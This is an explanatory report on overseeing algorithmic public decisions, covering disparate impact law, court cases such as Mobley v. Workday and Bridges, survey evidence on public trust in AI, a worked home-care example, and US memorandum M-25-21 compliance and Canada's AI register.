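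According to Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact*, the EEOC's new plan gives priority to intentional discrimination. The commission's only Democratic appointee objected that AI hiring tools can contain "inherent biases". The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau removed the effects test from its credit rules, effective 21 July 2026, but Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) cautions that courts may not accept the bureau's reading of the statute. The National Fair Housing Alliance's *NFHA et al v. CFPB et al* (2026), a complaint filed in May, asks a court to reject that reading.

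The statutes have not changed. JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies* (2026) notes that the June opinion on Title VII is not binding law and that workers can still bring disparate impact claims. The National Women's Law Center's *OLC EEOC Opinion Explainer* (2026) says the opinion can't alter existing law. Many states have their own protections, but the executive order directs federal officials to explore whether federal law overrides them. For now, a person with a disparate impact claim is more likely to need her own lawyer, because federal agencies are less likely to act for her.

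### The colour-blind argument and its critics

The Office of Legal Counsel argues that nearly every job requirement affects some groups more than others, so an employer that could be liable for unequal results has a reason to adjust its requirements until the results look acceptable. In the Office's view, changing a requirement because of its racial results is a decision based on race, and it harms whoever would have done better under the old requirement. The Office concludes that because the Constitution forbids the government to discriminate by race, the government may not pressure employers to do so either.

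Its main example is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). White firefighters in New Haven scored higher than others on a promotion exam, and the city threw out the results, saying it feared a disparate impact lawsuit. The Supreme Court ruled for the firefighters who lost their chance of promotion, because the city lacked strong evidence that it would have been liable. Justice Scalia wrote separately that disparate impact law puts "a racial thumb on the scales". The Department of Justice similarly argues that organisations receiving federal funds may not know about a disparity until they investigate, so the threat of liability pushes them to start counting people by race. The executive order adds that people should be treated as individuals, "not components of a particular race or group".

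On this view, a disparity is useful only as evidence that someone intended to discriminate. The Office of Legal Counsel would let an employer defend a practice by showing that it rationally serves a valid business purpose. The worker would have to prove that the specific practice caused the disparity and that an equally effective alternative exists. An employer could probably defend almost any hiring model that predicts performance better than chance.

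This reading is hard to reconcile with *Griggs*, where the Court said that Congress had aimed at the consequences of employment practices and "not simply the motivation". The Office of Legal Counsel answers that the case involved at least a serious risk of intentional discrimination. Duke Power had segregated its jobs by race and introduced a new test requirement on the day Title VII took effect. That is a fair point about the facts, but the Court decided the case assuming that the company had no discriminatory intent, and the text Congress added in 1991 doesn't require intent.

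Banks and colleagues distinguish between a system producing unequal results, its doing so through proxies, and a person noticing the results and trying to reduce them. Colour-blind reasoning can blur these distinctions, although a human decision-maker considers race only in the third case. A strict colour-blind rule would therefore allow the disparity to continue while putting the person who tried to fix it at legal risk. An employer that never tested its hiring model would be legally safer than one that tested it, found a gap and retrained it. Banks and colleagues predict that the Court's reasoning could lead to this result, but they say the Court should avoid it. They think the law should distinguish between using race to maintain a racial hierarchy and using it to dismantle one.

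They also offer a narrower reading of *Ricci*. New Haven discarded the results after candidates had spent months studying for the exam, but when an agency compares models before using one, nobody has relied on the result yet. Legal scholars disagree about how much this distinction helps. Banks and colleagues cite Daniel Ho and Alice Xiang, who expect courts to treat most methods of making algorithms fairer as affirmative action, and Pauline Kim, who argues that race-aware correction need not classify anyone by race.

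The colour-blind argument is strongest against the second home-care model, which would spare 70 people in group B by wrongly cutting care for 70 people in group A. It is much weaker against repairing the blank-answer fault. The agency would find the fault by comparing groups, but the repair would correct the same mistake for everyone and take no care away from anyone entitled to it. Forbidding even the comparison would protect nobody in group A, and would leave 25 of them with wrong cuts that the agency could have prevented.

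### Mobley v. Workday

The leading case on private AI screening tools is testing what the statutes still cover. In 2023 Derek Mobley sued Workday, whose software many large employers use to handle job applications. Mobley, who is black and over 40 and has anxiety and depression, had been rejected for more than 100 jobs at companies that used the software. In 2024 Judge Rita Lin let the case go forward on the theory that Workday could be liable as the employers' agent, and in 2025 she allowed other applicants over 40 to join the age claim.

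On 22 June 2026, Lin refused to dismiss most of the newer claims against Workday, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). In one, the plaintiffs allege that the software screens out people with disabilities through "proxy indicators" such as gaps in employment. Lin also held that California's discrimination law can protect applicants outside the state, because Workday allegedly acted from its headquarters there. She dismissed a claim on behalf of Asian American applicants because the plaintiffs had not followed the correct procedure to add it. Workday says that the claims are false, that its software looks only at qualifications and that it doesn't make hiring decisions. Lin has not decided whether the software discriminates.

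Disparities don't always involve race, as the disability claim illustrates. The Americans with Disabilities Act separately bans selection criteria that tend to screen out disabled people, unless there is a good reason for them. The Constitution doesn't require employers to ignore disability, so the colour-blind argument is a much weaker objection to that law. Disability law might also help home-care recipients more than Title VI would, if the model did worse for people with one kind of disability than for those with another.

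The case also shows how hard the first step of a disparate impact claim can be. Mobley can see his own rejections, but proving what caused them requires records that only Workday and the employers have. Few applicants could start such a case, since many don't know that software screened them.

### Duties to look for unequal effects

A different approach is to require public bodies to look for unequal effects themselves. The Dutch tax authority shows what can happen when a public body neglects such duties. For years it wrongly accused parents of childcare benefit fraud, and some had to repay tens of thousands of euros because of small paperwork mistakes. It used a model to pick out risky claims, and one input was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. A parliamentary inquiry called the affair an "unprecedented injustice", and the government resigned over it in January 2021. The Dutch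 data protection authority found this use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory, and later in 2021 it fined the tax authority €2.75 million.

The model openly used nationality as an input, so a review of its inputs could have found this before any parent was harmed. But removing nationality might not have been enough, because other inputs could still have singled out migrant families. Dutch law also forbids unjustified indirect discrimination, which resembles disparate impact. In 2022 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found enough evidence of unequal effects to presume discrimination, so the tax authority had to prove otherwise in individual cases. A US court applying *Davis* would expect the parents to prove a discriminatory purpose.

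British law imposes the duty more explicitly. The Equality Act 2010 requires public authorities to have due regard to the need to eliminate discrimination whenever they carry out their functions. South Wales Police used live facial recognition to scan crowds for people on a watchlist, and Ed Bridges, a Cardiff resident, challenged it. In August 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled for Bridges on several grounds, including that the police had never tried to satisfy themselves, directly or through an independent check, that the software was not biased by race or sex. The manufacturer had kept its training data confidential for commercial reasons, which the court understood, but the court held that this did not relieve the police of their duty. It also held that having an officer check each match did not relieve them of it, because the officer could make mistakes too.

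Bridges won because the police had not made a reasonable effort to find out whether the software was biased. The court did not find that it was. An outsider can prove this kind of failure without access to the code. Under a similar duty, the home-care agency would have had to compare groups A and B before it cut anyone's hours. It could have met the duty by testing the model properly, publishing the gap in wrong cuts and explaining why it still preferred the model to the nurses. The 200 people in group B would then need some other law to get their care back.

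## Measuring public trust and checking whether it is deserved

If the home-care agency published the gap in wrong cuts between groups A and B, trust in the programme would probably fall, especially in group B, even though the model would be no worse than before. If the agency said nothing, it would keep more of the public's trust, but the same 300 people would still go without care they need. An overseer therefore can't judge how well the system works by how much the public trusts it.

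Trust is still useful evidence. Recipients know things about their lives that the questionnaire leaves out, so unusual distrust in one group may point to a fault nobody has tested for. Trust also affects how many mistakes people find, because someone who trusts a letter has little reason to check it.

### Whether software can be trustworthy

The European Commission's expert group on AI organised its 2019 ethics guidelines around "trustworthy AI". The philosopher Thomas Metzinger, a member of the group, called the idea "conceptual nonsense" because only humans can be trustworthy or untrustworthy. Zanotti, Petrolo and colleagues (2023), in *Keep trusting! A plea for the notion of Trustworthy AI*, set out the argument behind this kind of objection:

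1. Something is trustworthy only if it has the right motives, goodwill or moral obligations towards whoever trusts it.
2. AI systems have none of these.
3. Therefore AI systems cannot be trustworthy.

The argument against calling a model trustworthy starts from the view, held by philosophers such as Annette Baier, that trusting someone means relying on their goodwill. On that view, people rely on seat belts but don't trust them, because they don't suppose that a seat belt wishes them well. If the argument is right, calling a model untrustworthy is also a mistake.

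Defenders of trustworthy AI usually reject that premise. Andrea Ferrario and colleagues define a doctor's trust in a medical AI as her willingness to rely on it without gathering more information about how well it works. She checks its results at first and eventually stops. This account doesn't require the AI to have motives, but it makes "trustworthy" mean little more than "reliable". Zanotti and colleagues want the word to also cover ethical choices in a system's design and use. They treat trust in AI as related to trust between people but distinct from it. Their proposal could explain why two home-care models with 300 wrong cuts each might not be equally trustworthy if one model's errors were concentrated in group B.

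Metzinger's objection is weaker than it sounds, because a model can deserve reliance in Ferrario's sense whether or not anyone calls that trust. If goodwill matters, the objection does show that we should look for it in the vendor, since the vendor can decide to conceal a fault from Mrs Hall and the model can't.

### Trust in the rules and in whoever enforces them

In *The Sanction of Authority*, Knowles and Richards (2021) object that researchers studying trust in AI usually imagine a user who assesses one system and then decides whether to adopt it. Members of the public often don't know they are dealing with AI, can't assess it if they do, and have no practical way to refuse it. Their distrust therefore doesn't push companies to improve, as a customer's distrust might.

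Knowles and Richards argue that the public can trust the wider set of rules for AI and the means of enforcing them. Hospital patients similarly trust a doctor they don't know, without checking the doctor's record, because they assume that someone else has checked it and that a dangerous doctor would lose the right to practise. For this to work, people must see that officials punish those who break the rules. The officials need enough power to do so, and must be subject to checks themselves.

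People form much of their opinion of such a system through the few representatives they meet. For Mrs Hall, that representative is Dana Ortiz. If Ortiz explains the rule, finds the mistake and corrects it, Mrs Hall has a reason to trust the programme even though she has learned nothing about the model. Knowles and Richards therefore put more weight on documents that outside auditors can check than on explaining AI to everyone. They think the public has good reason to withhold its trust if there is no effective regulation.

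Knowles and Richards's argument is theoretical, and the survey evidence for it is mixed. *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in the public sector* (OECD, 2026) draws on a 2025 survey across OECD member countries. People who trusted their government were more optimistic about its use of AI, as were people who thought it would regulate new technologies properly. This fits the argument, although some people may simply be more trusting of everything. The pattern doesn't hold between countries, so trust in an institution evidently doesn't always extend to the new things it does. In Norway, where trust in government is usually high, over 40% of people had low confidence in their government's use of AI.

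### What the 2026 surveys measured

*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five US surveys that used probability samples, meaning that pollsters chose people at random. Polls that anyone can join may be badly wrong. One found that 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth, while the Pew Research Center found 3% when it asked a random sample the same question.

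Every survey in the comparison found more negative than positive views of AI, but the size of the gap depends heavily on the question. Pew Research Center (2026) asked whether the increased use of AI in daily life made people more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. Only 9% chose "more excited", but another 37% said they were equally excited and concerned, so 9% is not the total share of Americans who are excited about AI. In March, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked about excitement and concern separately. It found that 35% of people were at least somewhat excited and 80% were at least somewhat concerned, so at least 15% must have been both.

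Offering an extra answer option can also affect a poll's results. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a September poll by AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and a research centre at the University of Chicago. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports a similar question from February that included "not sure" as an answer.

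| Survey of US adults | Question | Negative | Positive | Other answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, June, 3,488 people | More concerned or more excited? | 52% | 9% | 37% equally both |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, March, 1,397 people | Will AI do more harm or more good in your daily life? | 55% | 34% | 11% no opinion |
| Labow, September, 2,140 people | How fast is AI developing? | 64% too quickly | 8% too slowly | About 25% right pace |
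| Pew Research Center, February | How fast is AI advancing? | 63% too quickly | 2% too slowly | 19% right pace, 16% not sure |

Almost the same share of people answered "too quickly" in both polls about pace, but fewer chose the other answers in the poll that let them say they weren't sure. The polls were seven months apart, so the difference in wording may not be the only reason. Still, the worried people seem to have held firmer opinions than the rest.

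Changes over time are easy to misread too. In Pew's surveys, concerned Americans outnumbered excited ones by about two to one in 2021 and by more than five to one in 2026. As Roser notes, the 2021 question began with a short definition and referred to "artificial intelligence computer programs", so the change in wording might account for some of the shift. Between June 2025 and June 2026 the wording stayed the same, and concern rose from 50% to 52%, which is little more than sampling error could produce.

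People sometimes read more into poll results than the question supports. In September, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of people were very or somewhat concerned that future AI "could potentially threaten human survival". Roser takes this to mean that most Americans believe there is such a risk. That is fair if any risk counts, but someone can be somewhat concerned about an outcome they think is very unlikely.

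Opinions of AI in general also reveal little about trust in the people responsible for it. In the September Quinnipiac University Poll, 24% of people had some or a lot of trust in the leaders of AI companies. In Labow's figures, 39% trusted neither political party to handle AI well. Ipsos' *Conflicting Global Perceptions around AI present Mixed Signals for Brands* found that, on average across 30 countries, 54% trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly and 48% trusted companies that use AI to keep their data safe. This six-point difference is weak evidence for Ipsos' conclusion that people trust governments more than business on AI, because regulating a technology and protecting data are different jobs. Trust also varies widely between countries. According to Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, only 31% of Americans trusted their government to regulate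 AI responsibly, the lowest share in any country surveyed, compared with 81% of people in Singapore.

Yet 86% of Americans in the September Quinnipiac poll wanted to make AI developers meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development. People can want oversight while doubting those who currently provide it. But that doubt makes Knowles and Richards's remedy harder to apply in the United States, since passing a law may not reassure people who doubt that anyone will enforce it.

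Trust in courts is also distinct from trust in other institutions. A home-care recipient might distrust the vendor, the agency and the legislature but still expect a judge to treat her fairly. That expectation makes her more likely to appeal, and a question about "AI" won't measure it.

The OECD's questions are the closest match to the home-care programme. People rated from 0 to 10 how confident they were that government agencies using AI would achieve each of six outcomes, and the OECD counted 6 or more as confident. On average, 43% were confident of services better suited to individual needs and 42% of lower costs. Fewer were confident of fair treatment (35%), openness about how agencies use AI (34%) or protection for personal information (32%), and 35% were not confident of any of the six outcomes. The OECD asked about what agencies might do in future, and for some outcomes as many as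 a quarter of people were neutral or didn't know. Home-care recipients have received an actual decision, so their answers should be better informed.

Using AI more doesn't guarantee a good opinion of it. In a survey of 1,330 US adults early in 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found that 23% of heavy users viewed AI positively and 34% negatively, compared with 11% and 46% of people who didn't use it. In the March Quinnipiac University Poll, 51% had used AI to research a topic, but only 21% thought they could trust its information most or almost all of the time. People who use AI for research without usually trusting it are using it sensibly if they check what it tells them.

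### Why people accept decisions they dislike

Tom Tyler's theory of procedural justice is the best-known account of why people accept an authority. Tyler's team interviewed 1,575 Chicago residents in 1984 about the police and the courts, and interviewed 804 of them again a year later. Whether people regarded officials as legitimate depended heavily on how fairly they thought those officials had treated them, even when the result went against them. But people with a high opinion of the police may also remember an encounter as fairer than it was. The second round of interviews reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it.

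The theory emphasises voice, neutrality, respect and signs of good motives, which officials often give by explaining themselves. For Mrs Hall, voice means being able to say that her daughter has moved away. Neutrality means that Ortiz applies the same rule to everyone and relies on facts. Ortiz shows respect by speaking to her as an adult who runs her own life, and a good explanation responds to what she said.

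Psychologists have suggested two reasons why good treatment makes people more likely to accept a decision. The first is that people take good treatment as a sign that they are valued members of the community. The second is that people often can't tell whether a decision was correct, so they judge it by the procedure, which they can see. Judging by procedure is reasonable as long as good procedure tends to produce good decisions, but it also means an agency could win acceptance by improving only what people can see.

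People may think a procedure is fairer when they have a say, even if they can't change the outcome. In a 1990 experiment by Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley, an experimenter set students a target for a work task. Some students could comment before the decision, some only after it was announced, and some not at all. Those who commented too late to change anything still thought the procedure was fairer than those who had no say did, though less fair than those who commented beforehand did.

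Field trials have been less consistent. In Queensland, Lorraine Mazerolle and colleagues randomly assigned 60 roadside breath-testing operations to normal practice or to a script in which officers explained the test, invited comments and thanked the driver. Drivers who heard the script thought better of the police, although only about 13% of drivers returned the survey. When Sarah MacQueen and Ben Bradford tried a similar approach in Scotland, drivers became less satisfied with how the police had treated them. A script evidently isn't enough to produce fair treatment, and officers who resent it may do worse than officers given no script.

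Legal form can have a similar effect to good treatment. In a survey experiment by Fu, Xu and Zhang, which Abiri cites, urban residents in China gave the government credit for a proper legal basis even when the law did not clearly make the state's behaviour easier to predict.

### Experiments on automated decisions

Abiri expects even accurate decisions to look arbitrary when people can't see the reasons for them. Experiments suggest that reasons matter, but results and accuracy often matter more.

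In 2022 Kirsten Martin and Ari Waldman asked people to rate the legitimacy of companies' automated decisions from short descriptions. The descriptions varied randomly in the importance of the decision, its outcome, the data behind it and the safeguards around it. Good outcomes made decisions seem more legitimate. Notices and impact statements generally did not, but the chance to appeal helped when the outcome was bad. Most of these gains disappeared if the algorithm used a factor such as race or the day of the week. On this evidence, an appeal process would make the home-care cuts more acceptable, but not if recipients learned that a blank answer had determined their hours.

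Anne-Marie Nussberger and colleagues, also in 2022, published seven studies with 2,475 participants that directly compared accuracy with ease of understanding. People liked AI systems they could understand, especially when stakes were high or resources scarce. But in those situations they preferred accuracy if they couldn't have both. Home care is a high-stakes service with limited money, so recipients might well choose a more accurate model over one that is easier to understand.

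The March Quinnipiac poll seems to show the opposite. Pollsters asked people to suppose that AI had proved more accurate than a human at reading medical scans. Only 3% would rely on the AI alone, 14% on a human alone, and 81% wanted both. The pollsters' academic partner read this as distrust of AI, but people may also expect two readers to catch more mistakes than one. Research on human review shows that this expectation is often wrong, but someone who holds it is still trying to get the most accurate result.

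When Benjamin Chen, Alexander Stremitzer and Kevin Tobia asked Americans about human and AI judges, participants thought human judges were fairer. The gap narrowed when the AI judge held a hearing or gave a ruling that people could understand. But the preference for humans seemed to come more from beliefs about who would reach the right result than about who would consider the case thoroughly. If people infer accuracy from procedure, an experiment that changes only the procedure may also change how accurate they think the judge is.

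Trust also depends on the kind of openness. In a 2023 study by Stephan Grimmelikhuijsen, Dutch participants read about a refused visa or a suspicion of welfare fraud. Explaining the decision increased trust more than making the algorithm open to inspection, but the effects varied between the two situations. Most of these participants were judging imaginary cases, whereas René Kizilcec's 2016 study used the actual grades of 103 students on an online course. Students who got a lower grade than they expected trusted the grading system less, unless it explained how it had adjusted their classmates' marks. The benefit disappeared when it also showed them the raw marks and the calculation.

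### When trust rises but decisions don't improve

The main weakness of procedural justice as a guide to oversight is that signs of a fair process, such as giving reasons, can be easy to fake. In Ellen Langer's 1978 experiment, someone asked to go ahead of people waiting for a photocopier. With five pages to copy, 60% agreed when given no reason, 94% agreed when the person was in a rush, and 93% agreed when the only reason was "because I have to make copies". With 20 pages, 24% agreed with or without the empty reason, and 42% agreed when given the real one. This is mildly encouraging, because losing ten hours of care is a much bigger thing to accept than waiting for 20 pages to be copied, so people may be less easily swayed by an empty reason for it.

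More recent work on AI is less encouraging. Mark Steyvers and colleagues reported in 2025 that people had more confidence in a language model's answers when its explanations were longer, even though the extra length did not improve accuracy. In a 2025 study by Shruthi Shekar and colleagues, 300 people without medical training judged answers to patients' questions. They rated AI answers that doctors had marked as inaccurate about as trustworthy as doctors' own answers, and many said they would follow the AI's advice.

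Explanations can also make people worse at finding errors. Gagan Bansal and colleagues found in 2021 that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct. The same year, Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues published experiments with 3,800 participants, some of whom saw the inner workings of a simple model that predicted apartment prices. Those participants were less able to notice and correct the model's large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

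A human reviewer can give people the same false comfort. The Polish job counsellors changed fewer than one result in 100, but their role may have reassured people who assumed a counsellor had really considered their case.

Measures that build trust are not inherently deceptive. In a 2018 study by Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey, people forecasting students' test scores could choose to use an imperfect statistical model. Only 32% chose it when they had to accept its forecasts unchanged, compared with 76% when they could adjust each one slightly. Those who could adjust the forecasts did better because the model was more accurate than they were. If it had been less accurate than they were, the same control would have made their forecasts worse.

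The agency should still be courteous, but it shouldn't count the trust that courtesy earns as evidence about its model.

### A measurement plan for the home-care agency

The agency should ask separately about each thing people might trust, and pair each answer with a fact that would show whether the trust is deserved.

| What to measure | Question for recipients | Fact to compare it with |
|---|---|---|
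| Trust in the model | Would you accept the hours it sets without checking them? | Share of its results that are wrong |
| Trust in the vendor | If the company found a fault, would it tell the agency? | How promptly it has reported past faults |
| Trust in the agency | If your hours were wrong, would the agency correct them? | Share of wrong cuts it corrects |
| Trust in courts | If the agency refused, would a court treat you fairly? | How many people reach a court, and what happens to them |
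| Fair treatment | Did anyone listen to what you said about your needs? | Whether what people say ever changes a result |
| Perceived legitimacy | Should the agency be allowed to set hours this way? | No error rate can settle this; compare it with the statute and the public record |

Someone outside the agency should conduct the interviews, because people who depend on the agency for care may hesitate to criticise it. The interviewers should reach people in the evening as well as during the day, and include those who have left the programme. If the most distrustful people leave, average trust among the rest will rise even though nobody has changed their mind. The wording of the questions and the answer options should stay the same from year to year.

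With 600 people from each group, each result would have a margin of error of about four percentage points, which is enough to find a large difference between groups A and B. To find out whether people trust the model less when their cuts were wrong, the agency would also have to compare people whose cuts were wrong with people whose cuts were correct. If half of each of these groups trusted the model, trust would be unrelated to whether a cut was correct. A random sample of 200 cuts would include only about 30 wrong ones, so the two groups' trust would have to differ by roughly 19 points before chance became an unlikely explanation. A sample of 1,000 cuts would include about 150 wrong ones and lower that threshold to about nine points. Nurses should reassess every person in the sample, and interviewers should ask about trust before anyone learns the result. The agency should restore hours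 to everyone whose cut was wrong as soon as the interviews are over.

Suppose the agency first sends friendlier letters without changing the model, then a year later fixes the blank-answer fault that caused 100 wrong cuts. For simplicity, assume it assesses the same people's needs each year.

| | At the start | After friendlier letters | After the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A: people who trust the model | 55% | 66% | 66% |
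| Group A: wrong cuts | 100 | 100 | 75 |
| Group B: people who trust the model | 40% | 58% | 57% |
| Group B: wrong cuts | 200 | 200 | 125 |

The friendlier letters raised trust in group B by 18 points without correcting any wrong cuts. Trust hardly changed after the repair, which spared 75 people in group B a wrong cut. A manager whose bonus depended on trust would therefore fund more letters. The letters might also do harm. If the share of people with wrong cuts who appealed fell from 5% to 3%, nine people would get their hours back instead of 15.

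The table also shows why the agency shouldn't treat group B's distrust as a communications problem. At the start, people in group B trusted the model less and were three times as likely to suffer a wrong cut, so their caution was justified. After the repair, they are still two and a half times as likely to suffer one. If the rates became equal and the distrust remained, the agency could reasonably publish the figures, have an outside auditor confirm them, and give people time.

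Appeals are a better test of a letter than trust is. A good letter should lead more people with wrong cuts to appeal, without prompting many appeals from people whose cuts were correct. If letters like Mrs Hall's led 40% of the 300 people with wrong cuts to appeal, and 2% of the 1,700 with correct ones, the agency would receive 154 appeals, 120 of them justified. Average trust might well fall that year, because so many people had discovered a mistake.

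## Supervising a system in use

The home-care agency's tests measure the model as it was on the day of testing. Within a year, the model and the people who need care could both have changed, with the agency still relying on the same approval. An overseer needs a way to detect these changes and the power to respond.

### What each tool can detect

| Tool | What it could reveal about the home-care model | What it could miss |
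|---|---|---|
| Register: a public list of the systems an agency uses | That the model exists, what it does and who supplies it | Whether it works |
| Impact assessment: a written forecast of benefits and harms | That the software might read a blank answer as "needs no help" | Anything that changes after launch |
| Independent review: a check by someone who didn't build or buy the system | That nobody compared the model with the nurses | Whatever the agency or vendor doesn't show the reviewer |
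| Monitoring: repeated checks of the results | That wrong cuts have risen since the last update | Harms nobody measures |
| Incident reports: accounts of particular harms or near misses | That a man spent a weekend in bed because no aide came | Harms nobody recognises or dares to report |
| Waivers: written permission to skip a safeguard | Which safeguards the agency dropped, and why | Safeguards it dropped without asking |

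Overseers also need the power to stop a system. Without it, these tools only produce a better record of the harm.

Monitoring takes the most planning. A simple method would be to store 200 past cases and run them through the home-care model every week. If the vendor has changed nothing, all 200 predictions should match last week's. This would detect an unannounced update, but not a change in the people applying for care.

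To find out how many cuts are wrong, nurses would have to reassess people at home. Suppose the agency spreads its 2,000 cuts evenly over the year, nurses fully reassess 50 people chosen at random from each month's cuts, and the agency investigates if 13 or more of those cuts are wrong. At the usual error rate of 15%, nurses would find seven or eight wrong cuts in an average month. Chance alone would cause a false alarm in about 3% of months, or roughly once in three years. If an update doubled the error rate to 30%, the check would have about a 78% chance of raising an alarm in the first month and about a 95% chance of doing so within two months.

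A fault that affects ten people a year would hardly show up in monthly totals, but a single incident report might lead someone to it. This is one reason the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to a national authority.

All these checks depend on records. Under the National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials*, whether AI material counts as a federal record depends partly on whether US agencies rely on it to make decisions. Agencies may destroy some "intermediary" records as soon as they create the next record. If the home-care agency treated its calculations that way, it would have the same problem as Florida, whose software deleted the income figures behind its letters.

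### What M-25-21 requires of US agencies

*Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025) contains the US government's main rules for its own use of AI. Russell Vought, who directs the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal agencies, issued it as memorandum M-25-21 on 3 April 2025. It doesn't bind states, so the invented agency could ignore it, but it is one of the more detailed attempts to turn oversight into routine duties.

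Most of these duties apply only to "high-impact" AI, whose output is "a principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect. The effect may be on someone's rights or safety, or on access to things such as housing, credit, jobs and government services. Vought lists 15 categories that agencies must presume to be high-impact, including allocating care under public insurance and deciding whether people remain eligible for benefits. A federal version of the home-care model would almost certainly be on the list, and having a person approve each result would not automatically remove it.

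The memorandum excludes software that only follows rules written by people. Florida's Medicaid software worked that way, so a federal agency could run something similar without any of these safeguards. This is a serious gap, because wrongly losing health coverage harms a family just as much when the software is simple.

For high-impact AI, agencies must follow seven minimum practices:

1. Test the system before using it, with expected real-world results in mind.
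2. Complete an impact assessment that compares the AI with the existing process and covers its data, costs and effects on people's rights. An independent reviewer must comment, and a named person must sign to accept the risk.
3. Monitor the system for harm and for changes in how it performs.
4. Train the people who operate it.
5. Provide suitable human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe.
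6. Offer timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate.
7. Let users and the public give feedback, where appropriate.

The signature is a good idea because it makes one person answerable for the decision. An agency that can't see a vendor's code must still test the system, for example by sending it queries and studying the answers. But the independent reviewer works for the same agency and may hesitate to block a project that its leaders want. The practices include no general duty to tell people that AI affected a decision about them, so some won't know they have anything to appeal. The memorandum also gives the public no rights, so a person harmed by a breach would have to sue under some other law.

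An agency's chief AI officer may waive one of the practices for a particular system if following it would increase overall risk or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer must give reasons in writing, report the waiver to OMB within 30 days and recertify it every year, and the agency must publish a summary. Small, short pilots are exempt if the officer certifies them. Otherwise, agencies had a year to document that they followed the practices and had to stop any high-impact use that didn't comply.

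An agency can also decide that a system isn't high-impact. If the system falls in one of the 15 categories, the agency must record that decision and publish a summary. A waiver usually removes one of the seven practices and needs renewing, whereas reclassifying the system removes all seven. An agency short of staff therefore has more reason to reclassify than to ask for a waiver.

### What agencies had done by the deadline

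FedScoop, a news site that covers government technology, asked 28 agencies what they had done by 3 April 2026. Its article *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* describes very uneven results. The Department of Veterans Affairs had filled in all nine compliance fields for its 90 deployed high-impact uses, and had retired four others or moved them back to an earlier stage. NASA said its only high-impact use had proper safeguards, but its inventory showed the independent review was unfinished. The State Department's inventory gave no information about an appeal process for either of its two remaining high-impact uses.

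The Environmental Protection Agency reclassified a records system as not high-impact, and the Department of Energy did the same for two Microsoft Copilot tools at a national laboratory. The department also had one of the very few waivers, but it covered a document search tool that didn't need one because the department had classified it as not high-impact.

The departments of Justice, Homeland Security, Transportation, Commerce, and Health and Human Services had published no updated inventory. Homeland Security was using Mobile Fortify, an app that lets agents photograph people and identify them by biometric matching. The department had been under a partial government shutdown for more than 50 days, but agencies had known about the deadline for a year. An earlier review by the congressional watchdog GAO had already recommended that 15 agencies correct their inventories.

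The reclassifications may well have been right, since a general office assistant such as Copilot is seldom the main basis for a decision about anyone. The overall figures are harder to judge. According to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*, agencies reported about 3,600 uses for 2025 and labelled 12% of them high-impact. In 2024 they put about 16% in the comparable categories, which had different criteria. Part of the fall came from NASA, which listed 425 uses, up from 18, mostly because it included research. Without NASA, the 2025 share would be nearly 14%.

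Agencies also listed 110 uses that they had to presume were high-impact, but which they decided were not. Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution told FedScoop that many agencies argued the AI was not a "principal basis" for the decision, a test she called "extremely narrow". Sorelle Friedler, who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, thought it would be much easier to ask whether AI was part of the decision process. Her test would cover more harmless systems but would be harder to evade. Under the current test, an official in home care who nearly always accepts the model's figure could call it only advice.

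Later events suggest that classification is still a problem. The Small Business Administration had reported no high-impact uses by April. In September its inspector general called for better classification of such uses and for an AI governance board, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026). In August the government's personnel agency said that AI that helps evaluate job applicants probably isn't high-impact, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal* (2026). But M-25-21's list of high-impact uses includes pre-employment screening. The agency's position is consistent with that list only if the people hiring don't rely mainly on the AI, and experiments on human review cast doubt on whether they can always resist its advice.

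How much oversight is possible may depend on staffing. In *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*, Will (2026) reports that an IT official at the Department of Agriculture called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" after cuts. If an agency can't supply suitable human oversight for a high-impact system, even because of a staff shortage, M-25-21 requires it to obtain a waiver or stop using the system.

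### What Canada's register leaves out

In November 2025 Canada published its first government-wide AI register. Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026), in *Bureaucratic Silences*, examined all 409 entries, from 42 organisations. They counted the answers in fields such as status and developer, and coded what the descriptions revealed about the algorithm (its data, purpose and uncertainty), the bureaucracy around it (resources, training and law) and the judgement left to staff. One researcher did the first coding, and all four settled disagreements. They did not measure how often separate coders would agree, so their counts are firmer evidence than their coding of the descriptions.

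The register contains a good deal of information about tools but little about the people who use them. Departments use 86% of the systems internally, but entries rarely explain how staff learn to interpret a result or recognise a failure. Many entries describe error-prone tasks, such as classifying or summarising documents, without mentioning any limitation, and 24.4% don't specify their data. For example, a reader could learn that a department uses AI to check identity documents, but not what happens to someone whose photograph is blurred.

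Das and colleagues warn that such registers can become a "performative compliance exercise". Their evidence is about the register, not the systems, so a department may train its staff well without having reported it. The form partly explains such omissions, because none of the fields they list covers training or appeals. Canada also requires a separate impact assessment for automated decision systems, which may fill some of the gaps. The register doesn't show whether the more than 150 federal organisations missing from it use no AI or didn't report any.

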